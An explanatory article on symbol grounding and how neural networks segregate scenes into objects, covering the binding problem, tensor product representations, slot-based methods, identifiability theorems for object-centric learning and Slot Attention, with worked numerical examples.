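# Symbol grounding and the segregation of scenes into objects in neural networks

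## Why pixels do not come as symbols

Symbol grounding means connecting a symbol to what it stands for, through perception or action, so that its meaning does not depend on an outside interpreter. A symbol here is a discrete token, such as a word or a program variable, that keeps its identity when rules combine it with other tokens. Computers handle symbols easily, but a camera image is a grid of numbers for colour and brightness, and nothing in the grid marks where one object ends and the next begins. An artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, has to separate the objects in such an image before it can count, compare or name them. Researchers call this step segregation. It is one part of the binding problem, which is how to keep the features of one object together and apart from those of other objects.

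### Symbols defined by other symbols

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, conjectured in 1976 that a physical system for processing symbols has all it needs to produce human-like intelligent action. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) discusses this conjecture alongside the best-known reply to it, *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in such a system could mean anything to the system itself.

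Under Harnad's strict definition, a symbol system has tokens with arbitrary shapes and explicit rules that combine and recombine them by shape alone. The rules are themselves strings of tokens, and an observer can give the whole system a consistent interpretation. A thermostat is not a symbol system because, although it behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it contains no tokens for that rule that could enter into other rules.

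Suppose a person who knows no Chinese has to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters. Codebreakers have managed something like this with ancient scripts, but they already had a first language and a lifetime of experience to draw on. Harnad thinks the task would be impossible for someone learning a first language, even with all of Chinese literature to study. A machine that manipulates symbols by shape alone is in the same position, so whatever meaning its symbols have comes from the people who read them. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with the language model GPT-4, Harnad adds that the problem would not arise if words resembled the things they name, because the resemblance would connect them.

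Defenders of symbolic AI answered that it is enough to connect the system to the world in the right way, through cameras and other devices. In Harnad's view, this leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved, because something would still have to pick out the objects and events that the symbols refer to.

Harnad's own proposal starts from the senses. An iconic representation is an analog copy of the pattern that an object projects onto a sense organ, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. Superimposing two icons shows how alike they are, which is enough to tell two horses apart but not to identify them as horses, because icons vary endlessly and blend into one another. To identify a horse, a system needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from the mules and donkeys it might confuse with them. The name "horse", attached to such a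 feature detector, is an elementary symbol. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded in this way, the string "horse & stripes" can define "zebra", and a person who has never seen a zebra could use the definition to recognise one. He suggested that neural networks could learn the detectors from icons paired with feedback about their names.

He did not think every AI system needs grounding. An automated dictionary can do its job without it, though he thought grounded symbols might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Whether models trained only on text can connect words to anything but other words is a separate dispute. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates it for systems that compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols.

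### Grounded features that do not come apart

A perceiving network's internal numbers depend causally on the pixels, so they have the connection to the world that dictionary entries lack. The network's difficulty is in combining what it recognizes. Harnad conceded that names attached to input patterns are only an inert list until something can combine them into propositions.

The horse example also assumes that the shape of one horse has already been separated from the field and from the other horses. Harnad mentions the separation of figure from ground in a footnote, as one of several complications that he thinks do not affect his principle. He may be right about the principle, but a network that receives a whole photograph still has to separate each horse from its surroundings.

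A small calculation shows why. Take a network layer with four units, which respond to red, green, apple and pear. The activity of the layer is a feature vector, a list of numbers that each give the strength of one feature. A red apple produces (1, 0, 1, 0) and a green pear produces (0, 1, 0, 1). If both are in view and the layer adds up their features, the result is

(1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1).

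Now put a green apple next to a red pear:

(0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1).

The two scenes have become the same vector, so no later layer can recover which colour went with which fruit, however long it is trained. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses this pair of fruits to illustrate what the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg called the superposition catastrophe. Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first neural networks, had described a simple form of it in 1961. People also sometimes report objects that combine the colour of one item with the shape of another when a display appears very briefly and their attention is overloaded.

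In research on the internals of language models, "superposition" also means that a layer of *n* dimensions represents many more than *n* features, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) explains. The superposition catastrophe is a different problem. It concerns which features go together, and it occurs even when every feature has its own unit.

A network could avoid this problem by learning one unit for each combination, such as a "red apple" unit and a "green apple" unit. Ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 units instead of 20, and adding ten sizes would bring the total to 1,000 instead of 30. A more serious drawback is that a "red apple" unit and a "red pear" unit have nothing in common, so the network can no longer compare the two fruits by colour, and what it learns about one red thing does not carry over to another.

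### Containers, tags and products

We can add the two fruits and still keep them apart by giving each object a second vector, its role, and multiplying the object's vector by its role before adding. In this example, the apple's role is (1, 1) and the pear's is (1, −1). We multiply each of the object's four numbers by each of the role's two numbers, which gives a table of four rows and two columns. The sums of these tables for the two scenes are as follows.

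| Feature | Plain sum, both scenes | Red apple and green pear | Green apple and red pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| green | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| apple | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| pear | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The scenes now differ because the row for red matches the row for apple in the first and the row for pear in the second. If the two fruits exchange roles, every second number changes sign, but the matching rows still match.

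The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced this scheme in 1990 and called it tensor product representation. It represents a scene as a sum over objects, M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …, where each f is a filler (here, the features of a fruit) and each r is its role. Recovering an object from M is called unbinding. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the method, which is to find for each role a vector whose product with that role is 1 and with every other role is 0, and then multiply M by it. For the role (1, 1) that vector is (½, ½). Applied to the first scene, it gives 1 for red, 0 for green, 1 for apple and 0 for pear, which is exactly the red apple. Exact recovery requires linearly independent roles, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. Roles of two numbers therefore allow only two objects, and a third requires longer roles.

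Tensor products are one of three places where a network can store information about which feature belongs to which object. The simplest alternative is to give each object a separate container, called a slot. Slots are interchangeable vectors, each meant to hold the description of one object. Greff and colleagues point out that slots are a special case of the tensor product. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two columns of the table are the apple vector and the pear vector. Because all slots share one format, the network can compare their contents directly. But since the slots are interchangeable, nothing determines which one should take the apple, so some procedure, such as competition between the slots, has to decide.

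A network can also keep a single set of shared features and tag each active one to mark which object it belongs to. One hypothesis is that the brain does this by synchronizing the firing of neurons that respond to features of the same object. An artificial counterpart uses complex numbers, whose size gives the strength of a feature and whose angle gives its object. Tagging becomes difficult when two objects share a feature. If a red apple is next to a red pear, the one unit for red has to carry two tags at once.

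The product handles that case. The row for red becomes (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), and unbinding still returns a red apple and a red pear. But the product grows quickly with the number of roles. Binding a filler of 100 numbers to one role of 100 numbers needs 10,000 entries, and binding it to two such roles at once needs a million. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) gives the general count as *d* to the power of (*k* + 1), for *k* roles and vectors of length *d*.

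### Segregation, representation and composition

The arithmetic above starts with separate vectors for the apple and the pear, which a camera does not supply. Greff and colleagues therefore divide the binding problem into three parts, and the storage schemes above address only one of them.

Segregation means forming entities from raw input. In the example, the network has to turn pixels into one vector for the apple and another for the pear. Greff and colleagues argue that a network has to learn this mostly without labels, because possible objects are too varied for anyone to annotate and because what counts as an object depends on the task.

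Representation means keeping those entities separate once the network has formed them. The features of one object must not interfere with those of another, yet all objects need a common format so that relations such as "larger than" or "same colour as" can apply to any pair. The separation also has to work for combinations of features that are new to the network.

Composition means using the entities in relations and inferences. If a ball outweighs a box on one balance and a star outweighs the ball on another, a person who has seen both can predict that the star will outweigh the box. To do the same, a network needs to represent "heavier than" separately from the objects, so that it can apply the relation to a pair it has not seen together.

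The parts depend on one another, and a failure in composition can force a change in segregation. Greff and colleagues give the example "The old man the boat". Most readers first group "the old man" as a person and then find no verb. The sentence makes sense only after they regroup the words, with "the old" as the subject and "man" as the verb.

"On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks" (2020) attributes a range of failures to the lack of a binding mechanism. Its examples include image classifiers that relied more on texture than on shape, and agents trained on the video game Breakout that failed when the paddle was moved slightly. The paper acknowledges that large language models were generalising well, but questions whether more data and bigger networks would lead to similar generalisation from raw perceptual input.

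For text, there is now evidence that ordinary training alone produces a good deal of binding. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted tensor product formulas to the internal vectors of seven language models. When they replaced the internal vectors for the input in one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, with vectors computed from the formula, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on each of six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They could also change which words were bound together. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a modifier of the object and added it back as a modifier of the subject, and the model then behaved as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, the intended change occurred about 90 percent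 of the time.

This weakens the claim that networks cannot bind without a purpose-built mechanism. But the researchers chose the candidate roles themselves, so the fit shows that role-filler structure is present but not how the model builds it. More important for vision, a language model receives its sentence already divided into tokens, so the experiment bears on representation and composition but not on segregation.

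The evidence for images is less settled. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) compares slot-based representations with the undivided features of large image networks and finds that the slots consistently do worse on visual reasoning and related tasks. This result applies to existing slot methods and leaves open whether the undivided features store, in some other form, which parts of an image belong to which object.

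### One network or two systems

Greff and colleagues argue that perception and reasoning should both happen inside a neural network. The alternative is a hybrid in which a network turns the image into symbols and a conventional program reasons with them, which would combine the network's strength in perception with the program's strength in reasoning. They give three reasons against the hybrid. An engineer has to choose the symbols for each new domain, which is hard where nobody has the expertise. The fixed interface between the two parts keeps perception and reasoning from adapting to each other. Finally, the brain is evidence that a system can behave like a symbol manipulator without containing explicit symbols.

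The second reason is the strongest, as "The old man the boat" illustrates. Readers tend to group "old man" together at first, then have to regroup the words. A reasoner that receives finished symbols from a separately trained vision module cannot get a different grouping when the first one fails. The third reason is weaker because the brain shows that such a solution exists but not how to train one.

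People who build hybrids see the division as an advantage. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a system whose first stage splits an image into slots and assigns concepts to each, guided by a small number of labels. Because the second stage is separate, the system's designers can choose different reasoners for combinatorial and numerical puzzles, and a person can inspect the concepts that pass between the stages. Harnad, who stands somewhere between the camps, called his scheme a hybrid but rejected a free-standing symbolic module, because symbols disconnected from their sensory detectors would lose their grounding.

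Both designs still have to segregate the scene into objects. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) argues that a hybrid's rules apply to objects, so its reasoner is of little use unless the objects in the input have already been identified. Even a slot that captures a definite region of the image may not correspond to any object that the rules mention.

### Network terms and evaluation scores

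The autoencoder is a standard component of methods for finding objects without labels. It consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so it needs no labels. This goal doesn't require a separate vector for each object, because a single vector can mix information about everything in the image as long as the decoder can rebuild the image from it.

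Attention routes information through a network differently for each input. The network compares a query vector with every available item, turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the items. If two items have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is mostly the first item. When the items are places in an image, the weights form a soft mask, a map of how strongly each place contributes.

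A vision transformer, an image network built on attention, first cuts the picture into small square patches and treats each patch as one input token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, yields 256 tokens. These tokens are discrete, but they do not correspond to objects, because a horse covers many patches and a patch on its outline contains both horse and grass.

Many recent methods start from a self-supervised encoder. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe self-supervision as training that does not rely on manually labelled data. Examples include autoencoders and DINOv2, an image network based on a vision transformer. The encoder produces a feature vector for each image patch, and the object-finding method works on those vectors instead of on colours.

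Segregation usually produces a set of masks, each containing the pixels assigned to one object. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category, so two touching apples become a single region labeled "apple". Instance segmentation gives each apple its own mask. Segregation is closer to instance segmentation, since a system that merges the two apples cannot count them.

Researchers often use two scores to evaluate masks. If the first three pixels in a strip of six object pixels belong to an apple and the last three to a pear, a method that puts pixels 1 to 4 in one group and pixels 5 and 6 in another has misplaced only pixel 4.

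Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where a predicted mask and the true mask overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A perfect mask has an IoU of 1. For the apple, the masks overlap on three pixels and together cover four, so the IoU is 0.75.

The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, looks at pairs of pixels and so does not need to match predicted groups to true objects. Six pixels form 15 pairs. The true grouping puts 6 pairs together, the prediction puts 7 together, and they agree on 4 of these. Random groupings of the same sizes would agree on 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs on average. The score is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that could be had, with the average of 6 and 7 as the ceiling:

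(4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32.

ARI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. Foreground ARI, the version common in this field, leaves out all background pixels, so it does not penalize a predicted group for spreading onto the background. If the predicted apple group also covers eight pixels of the table behind the apple, foreground ARI stays at 0.32, while the apple's IoU falls from 0.75 to 3/12, or 0.25.

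## What makes something an object, and when objects can be recovered without labels

Intersection over union and the adjusted Rand index compare a predicted grouping with a true one, so somebody must already have decided what the objects are. A network that learns without labels has to rely instead on some property that objects have and arbitrary groups of pixels lack. Greff and colleagues note that philosophers, linguists and psychologists have never agreed on a definition of an object, so they start from what objects are useful for.

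### Predictable from within, independent of the surroundings

A perceiver benefits from units that it can describe once and use again in other settings. Greff and colleagues illustrate this with three balloons in front of a forest. A viewer can fill in the missing half of a half-covered balloon, but if the whole balloon is covered, the viewer fills the gap with trees, because nothing in the forest indicates that a balloon is there. The balloon's outline is a good place to divide the image because the parts of the balloon predict one another, while the forest does not predict the balloon. A unit made of the balloon and the trees around it would be much less useful, since that combination is unlikely to appear elsewhere.

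This criterion allows several good ways to divide a scene, each a different compromise between smaller units, which are easier to reuse, and larger ones, which capture more of the scene's regularities.

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century had already listed cues that make people group things together. People tend to group items that look alike (the law of similarity) and items that move together (the law of common fate). Both laws fit the balloon criterion, because parts that share a colour or a motion predict one another. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-old infants a rod with a block in front of its middle. When the two visible ends moved together, the infants afterwards looked longer at a broken rod than at a whole one, which suggests that they had expected a single rod. When the rod stood still, they showed no such preference,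 even though the ends matched in colour and lined up. Some researchers now use the term "Spelke object" for a group of pixels that moves together.

### One scene, several groupings

A house consists of a roof and walls, and the walls contain windows and a door. Any of these can serve as an object, and the right level depends on the task. In an example from Greff and colleagues, someone moving a stack of chairs to another room does best to treat the stack as one object. Someone counting the chairs needs each chair separately, and someone repairing a chair needs its parts.

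Other groupings do not fit into a single hierarchy. A page of text divides into lines or into sentences, but a sentence can start in the middle of one line and end in the middle of the next. A tiled floor can look like rows or columns. People switch between such groupings but see only one at a time, which psychologists call multistable perception. Greff and colleagues consider this a sensible design for a network too, because a page can hold more than 3,000 letters, and representing every letter, word, line and sentence at once would be impractical and mostly useless. They propose a process that can settle into any of several stable states, each a complete and coherent grouping. The task or a memory can push the process from one state to another.

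The grouping also has to persist over time. In the game of cups and balls, a player has to keep track of which of three identical cups hides the ball as the cups change places. Identity also matters for learning. The owner of a three-legged dog sees that dog far more often than any other, but does not conclude that dogs usually have three legs, because all those sightings count as evidence about one animal.

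This also applies to hearing and touch. When two people speak at once, a microphone records the sum of their voices, so a listener cannot separate them by assigning each moment of the recording to one speaker. A person writing can distinguish the touch of finger on finger, finger on pen, and hand on paper, and connects the pen they feel with the pen they see.

### Why the images alone do not settle the grouping

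Researchers who study when learning can succeed usually describe a scene by latent variables. These are hidden numbers, such as the position and colour of each object, that a function called the generator turns into an image. They hope that a network trained only on the images will find the same variables, or an equivalent form of them. The variables are identifiable if the images permit only one answer.

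They usually are not. Suppose every image shows an apple and a pear at horizontal positions s₁ and s₂, which vary independently and follow the same bell curve around zero. Now define

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

These two numbers also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A decoder can calculate the positions from u and v, since s₁ = (u + v)/√2 and s₂ = (u − v)/√2, and draw exactly the same images. A network that learned u and v would therefore fit the data as well as one that learned the positions, even though changing u alone moves both fruits.

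Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that, without limits on the generator, infinitely many sets of independent variables always explain the same data. The ambiguity is therefore not due only to the unusual symmetry of the bell curve. Other distributions remove it when the generator simply adds up weighted latent variables, but images do not arise that way.

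The construction behind such results goes back to Georges Darmois in 1952, according to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023). People's heights and weights, for example, depend on each other. Suppose we replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. If independence is the only test, height now counts as one of the hidden causes of the data. Starting from weight instead gives a different pair of causes, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that every ordering of the variables gives its own solution. The same procedure applied to images would accept the brightness of any single pixel as a hidden cause of the scene.

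Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a neural network cannot learn to separate the underlying factors without inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others that fit equally well. In their experiments, they also found no way to tell without labels which trained models had separated the factors well.

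Any method that finds objects without labels relies on an assumption, even if its designers don't state it. Assuming that latent variables are independent is not enough to find them, and that assumption is false for objects.

### A condition on how scenes are rendered

Separate objects can be statistically dependent. For example, a picture that contains a coffee cup is more likely to contain a table. For this reason, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, do not assume that the latent variables are independent. They assume only that every combination of latent values can occur, and place their other conditions on the generator.

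The generator f maps slots of latent variables, z₁, …, z_K, to an image. Each object has its own slot, and all slots have the same length. f must be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. The conditions concern the Jacobian of f, a table of how much each pixel changes when each latent variable changes slightly.

For example, suppose an apple covers pixels 1 to 3 of a six-pixel strip and a pear covers pixels 4 to 6. Each fruit has two latent variables, one for the brightness of its left pixel and one for the brightness of its right pixel. The brightness of its middle pixel is the sum of the two. The Jacobian is as follows.

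| Pixel | Apple, left | Apple, right | Pear, left | Pear, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first condition is compositionality, which requires that each pixel depend on at most one slot. If I_k is the set of pixels that depend on slot k, then I_k and I_j must not overlap when k ≠ j. In the table, no row has nonzero entries under both fruits. The sets may change from scene to scene, as they must if objects move.

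Compositionality keeps two slots from drawing the same object but does not keep one slot from drawing two objects. The second condition, irreducibility, rules that out with the help of the rank of a matrix, which here is the number of latent variables it takes to produce a set of pixels. However we divide the pixels of one object into two groups S₁ and S₂, the ranks must satisfy

rank(S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(S₁) + rank(S₂).

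The whole apple has rank 2, because row 2 is the sum of rows 1 and 3. If we split off any one pixel, that pixel has rank 1 and the other two together have rank 2, for a total of 3. This total is greater than the rank of the whole, so the parts share information and the apple is irreducible. If the middle pixel instead depended only on the left variable, pixels 1 and 2 together would have rank 1 and pixel 3 would have rank 1. Their sum would equal the rank of the whole, so by this definition the apple would be two objects.

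The goal is slot identifiability, which means that each true slot corresponds to exactly one learned slot, which contains all of the true slot's information and nothing about any other object. The learned slots may be in a different order and may encode their contents in a different form. Brady and colleagues prove that if the true generator is compositional and irreducible, every smooth, invertible encoder whose inverse is also compositional achieves slot identifiability.

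The proof works by counting latent variables. A model of the two fruits has two slots with two variables each. If it puts pixels 1, 2 and 4 in one slot and pixels 3, 5 and 6 in the other, the first slot needs two variables for pixels 1 and 2 and a third for pixel 4, but it has only two. Any other grouping that divides the apple fails in the same way, because the apple's parts then need at least three variables and the pear at least two, while the model has four in total. A slot that held both whole fruits would need four variables by itself. The model could avoid this shortage if one pixel depended on both slots, but then its decoder would no longer be compositional. The variables u and v from the previous example also make the decoder non-compositional, since the pixels of each fruit would depend on both.

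The count also shows that the theorem requires slots with no more variables than the scene needs. If each slot had three variables, the wrong grouping, with pixels 1, 2 and 4 in one slot and 3, 5 and 6 in the other, would fit exactly. In practice, researchers rarely know how many variables a scene has and usually give the slots more than enough.

### Tests on synthetic data and existing models

To turn the theorem into a training goal, Brady and colleagues combine two quantities. The reconstruction error of an autoencoder measures how far the encoder and decoder are from inverting each other. The compositional contrast measures how far the decoder is from compositionality. For every pixel and every pair of slots, it multiplies the pixel's sensitivity to one slot by its sensitivity to the other, and it adds up all the products:

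C = Σₙ Σ_{k<j} ‖∂fₙ/∂z_k‖ · ‖∂fₙ/∂z_j‖.

For the two fruits, C is 0. If the pear cast a faint reflection on pixel 3, with a sensitivity of 0.5, that pixel would contribute 1 × 0.5 and C would be 0.5. A second theorem shows that the encoder identifies the slots if both quantities reach exactly zero.

They first tested this on artificial data that satisfied the assumptions. A small network turned each slot of three latent variables into 20 output numbers, and the researchers trained 180 autoencoders on scenes with two, three or five slots. They scored each autoencoder by how well a learned slot predicted its matching true slot, minus how well it predicted any other. All the models that reached both low reconstruction error and low contrast scored highly, while those that reconstructed well but kept a high contrast did worse. Correlations between the objects made little difference to this pattern,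 as the theorem predicts.

The second test used images of two to four simple shapes and three existing types of model, including Slot Attention, in which slots compete for parts of the image. None of these models explicitly minimises the contrast, but across all three types, lower contrast and lower reconstruction error generally went with better identification. This is a correlation on simple images, but it suggests that the designs work partly because they push the decoder towards one slot per pixel.

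It also showed that the slots used some of their spare capacity to store information about other objects, since each shape had five properties but each slot had 16 numbers. The decoder presumably ignored this extra information, so the masks could look correct even when a slot contained information about more than one object. A score such as foreground ARI would not detect this problem.

### New combinations of known objects

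A model that identifies slots in familiar scenes may still fail on unfamiliar ones. For example, its training data may include red squares and blue triangles, but never the two together. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) asked when an autoencoder can handle such a scene if it was trained on every state of each object but not every combination of states.

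The decoder is the easier half of the problem. Wiedemer's team require it to be additive, meaning it draws each slot as a separate image and adds the images together. How it draws the red square then cannot depend on the other slot's contents, so a decoder that has learned to draw the square next to one shape will draw it correctly next to any other.

The encoder, however, never received the new combination and may return the wrong slots for it. To address this, the decoder supplies the missing images during training. The system mixes slots from two different images into a new scene, decodes it and encodes the result again. A penalty called compositional consistency pushes the encoder to return the same slots that were decoded. Wiedemer and colleagues proved that an autoencoder with an additive, compositional decoder identifies the slots in all combinations if this penalty and the reconstruction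 error are both zero.

Slot Attention in its usual form satisfies neither requirement. Its decoder makes the masks of all slots sum to 1 at each pixel, so every slot influences how the others appear. On images of two shapes that never overlap, its slots explained 99 percent of the variation in the true slots for familiar combinations and 81 percent for new ones. An additive decoder alone raised the score on new combinations only to 83 percent. Adding the consistency penalty raised it to 92 percent, and replacing the slots' random starting values with fixed ones raised it to 94. The error on new combinations therefore came mostly from the encoder. But these scenes were very simple, and Wiedemer and colleagues note that randomly mixing slots from richer scenes could produce nonsensical images, such as one with two backgrounds.

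### Letting objects interact

The one-slot-per-pixel rule excludes much of what happens in real scenes. A polished cube can reflect a cylinder next to it, so the pixels on the cube's side depend on both objects. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with the weaker rule that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. For example, the front half of a car has to move with the back half for the car to stay intact, while the whole car can move without affecting the structure of the street.

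Higher derivatives make "more complex" precise. For example, a variable *a* from the apple and a variable *b* from the pear have no interaction, or order 0, if they never affect the same pixel. If a pixel's value is a + b, both affect it, but its response to *a* is the same whatever *b* is, so the interaction has order 1. If the value is a × b, then *b* changes how strongly the pixel responds to *a*, and the interaction has order 2. In general, an interaction has at most order *n* if all mixed derivatives above order *n* are zero. Interaction asymmetry holds if, for some *n*, different slots interact with at most order *n*, but no slot can be split into two parts whose interaction also has at most order *n*.

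Brady and colleagues proved, for *n* up to 2, that an invertible model whose slots interact with at most order *n* recovers the true slots if two further technical conditions hold, one on the independence of the derivatives and one on the shape of the training data. They expect the same to hold for higher orders. Such a model cannot divide one object between two slots, because it would have to reproduce the complex interaction between the object's halves as an interaction between slots, which the limit on order rules out. The 2023 theorem is the case *n* = 0.

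The same limit helps with new combinations. Apart from a separate term for each slot, such a generator contains only polynomials of degree *n* or less. If we know a polynomial's degree and its values in a small region, we can determine it everywhere, just as a short piece of a straight line determines the whole line.

Two voices in one recording are a clear example of order 1, because sound waves add. A shadow is closer to order 2, because it multiplies the brightness of the surface it falls on. But the polynomial form fits a real shadow only roughly, because the shadow's outline depends on the object's position and shape in a more complicated way.

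Penalising high derivatives directly takes too much computation for real networks. Brady and colleagues instead used a decoder in which each pixel attends to the slots, and penalised the products of the attention weights. A pixel that splits its attention 0.5 to 0.5 between two slots adds 0.25 to the penalty, a 0.9 to 0.1 split adds 0.09, and attention to a single slot adds nothing. A second penalty discourages the use of unnecessary latent variables. They tested the combination on CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated images of two to six geometric solids with shadows and reflections. The results below give two scores as percentages. The grouping score is an ARI computed by assigning each pixel to the slot with the most influence on it, and the separation score is that slot's share of the total influence on the pixel, averaged over pixels.

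| Model | Grouping | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-based decoder, no penalty | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Interaction penalty only | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Capacity penalty only | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Both penalties | 96.5 | 83.8 |
| Slot Attention, each slot drawn separately | 97.0 | 95.3 |

The capacity penalty accounted for most of the improvement, as expected from the counting argument, and the interaction penalty on its own made the results worse. The last model separates the slots best, but it fails to reproduce the reflections because its decoder lets slots have almost no effect on one another's pixels.

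### Why the constraint belongs in the decoder

All these theorems constrain the decoder, but most successful vision networks are encoders with no decoder to invert. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* whether the same constraint could be applied directly to an encoder. A decoder takes slots as its input, so the constraint that two slots must not interact is a statement about known variables and has the same form for every combination of objects. An encoder takes pixels, so its version of the constraint depends on which changes to the pixels correspond to possible changes in the scene, and nobody knows that in advance for combinations outside the training data.

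They tested this on realistic computer-generated pictures of animals. Encoders trained from scratch were almost perfect on familiar combinations, and they got at least 96 percent of the images right with new pairs of animals that never overlapped. With familiar animals on new backgrounds, the encoders trained with labels fell to almost zero, and one trained without labels fell to about 8 percent. Accuracy rose considerably when the system also trained on recombined slots, as in Wiedemer and colleagues' method, and again when it adjusted the slots for each image until the decoder reproduced that image.

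But encoders pretrained on very large image collections also did well on the new backgrounds. A model can therefore handle new combinations through a decoder with the right structure or through pretraining on a great deal of data.

### Occlusion, shadows and transparency

Compositionality fails when one opaque object stands in front of another. Most pixels show only one of the objects, but Brady and colleagues point out that a pixel on the edge between them depends on both. Invertibility can fail as well. If something covers a balloon entirely, the balloon affects no pixel, so no encoder can recover its position from that image.

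Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) treat these cases most systematically, in *Mechanistic Independence*. They proved identifiability under several alternative conditions and checked each against ordinary scenes. They also dropped the requirement that the generator be fully invertible, which matters because swapping the contents of two slots usually leaves the image unchanged, so the image alone cannot determine which slot held which object.

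| Condition on different objects | What it permits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| They affect separate pixels | Objects that do not overlap | Partial occlusion, shadows, reflections, transparency |
| Their contributions add up | Transparency, if colours add exactly and nothing refracts | Most occlusion, shadows and reflections |
| Neither affects only pixels that the other also affects | Partial occlusion, shadows, reflections | An object visible only through its reflection |
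| Mixing their variables always makes the Jacobian less sparse | Considerable overlap | No simple rule if objects have several variables |

The third condition compares individual latent variables, and its theorem needs some additional assumptions. The fourth is looser than the first, because objects that affect separate pixels always satisfy it. A Jacobian is sparse if most of its entries are zero. The idea is that describing a scene by its true objects leaves more zeros than any description that mixes them. If each object has only one variable, this can fail only when an object shares more than half of the pixels it affects with other objects. However, nobody can optimise the condition directly.

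Matthes and colleagues therefore tried the compositional contrast as a substitute, on artificial data with adjustable overlap. With small overlaps, it still led to the correct slots, even though the true generator's contrast was no longer zero. As the overlap grew, more training runs ended in poor solutions. So the theory now covers a good deal of occlusion and shadow, but its training methods are reliable only when there is little of either.

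### Parts and wholes

The conditions also have to determine which level in the hierarchy of parts counts as an object. Suppose a set of images shows a house with three latent variables, for its position, the colour of its roof and the colour of its walls. The roof depends on the position and its own colour, so it has rank 2, as do the walls, while the whole house has rank 3. Since 3 is less than 2 + 2, the roof and the walls belong to one object. If the house never moves in another set of images, the roof and the walls have rank 1 each and the house has rank 2, so they count as two objects. The same image could appear in both sets, so whether the roof and the walls form one object depends on what can vary across the set.

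Matthes and colleagues represent each latent variable as a point and connect two points if both variables affect the same pixel. The objects are the connected clusters, provided that no other way of encoding the variables would break them up further. In the house example, position connects the two colours. Lighting is a difficulty for this definition, because the brightness of a lamp that lights the whole room affects every pixel and so connects all the clusters into one.

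Brady and colleagues leave part-whole hierarchies to future work, because the parts of an object interact when the scene is rendered, which would require a different definition of compositionality. Identifiability is also in tension with what Greff and colleagues ask of segregation, because it means that the data permit only one answer, apart from the order and encoding of the slots. If the chairs in a stack can move separately, that answer is always the individual chairs, even for someone who wants to carry the stack. Switching between groupings, as people do when they see a tiled floor as rows on one occasion and columns on another, requires information that is not in the images, such as the task.

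## Slots that compete to explain an image

The identifiability theorems constrain the decoder, but a working system also needs an encoder that assigns parts of the image to slots. Since 2020, most systems have used Slot Attention for this, a module that divides the image among the slots over a few rounds. It replaced several slower methods. Its main weaknesses are that the designer has to choose the number of slots and that the slots' starting values are random.

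### Windows, masks and repeated guesses

In *Attend, Infer, Repeat*, Eslami, Heess and colleagues (2016) built a network called AIR that handles one object at a time. At each step, the network predicts whether the image contains another object. If so, it outputs the position and scale of a window, compresses the window's contents into a code, redraws the object from the code and adds the drawing to a canvas. Training rewards an accurate canvas but penalizes every object, so the network learns to stop when nothing is left to draw. Trained on 60,000 images with zero, one or two handwritten digits, AIR learned to find and count the digits without labels.

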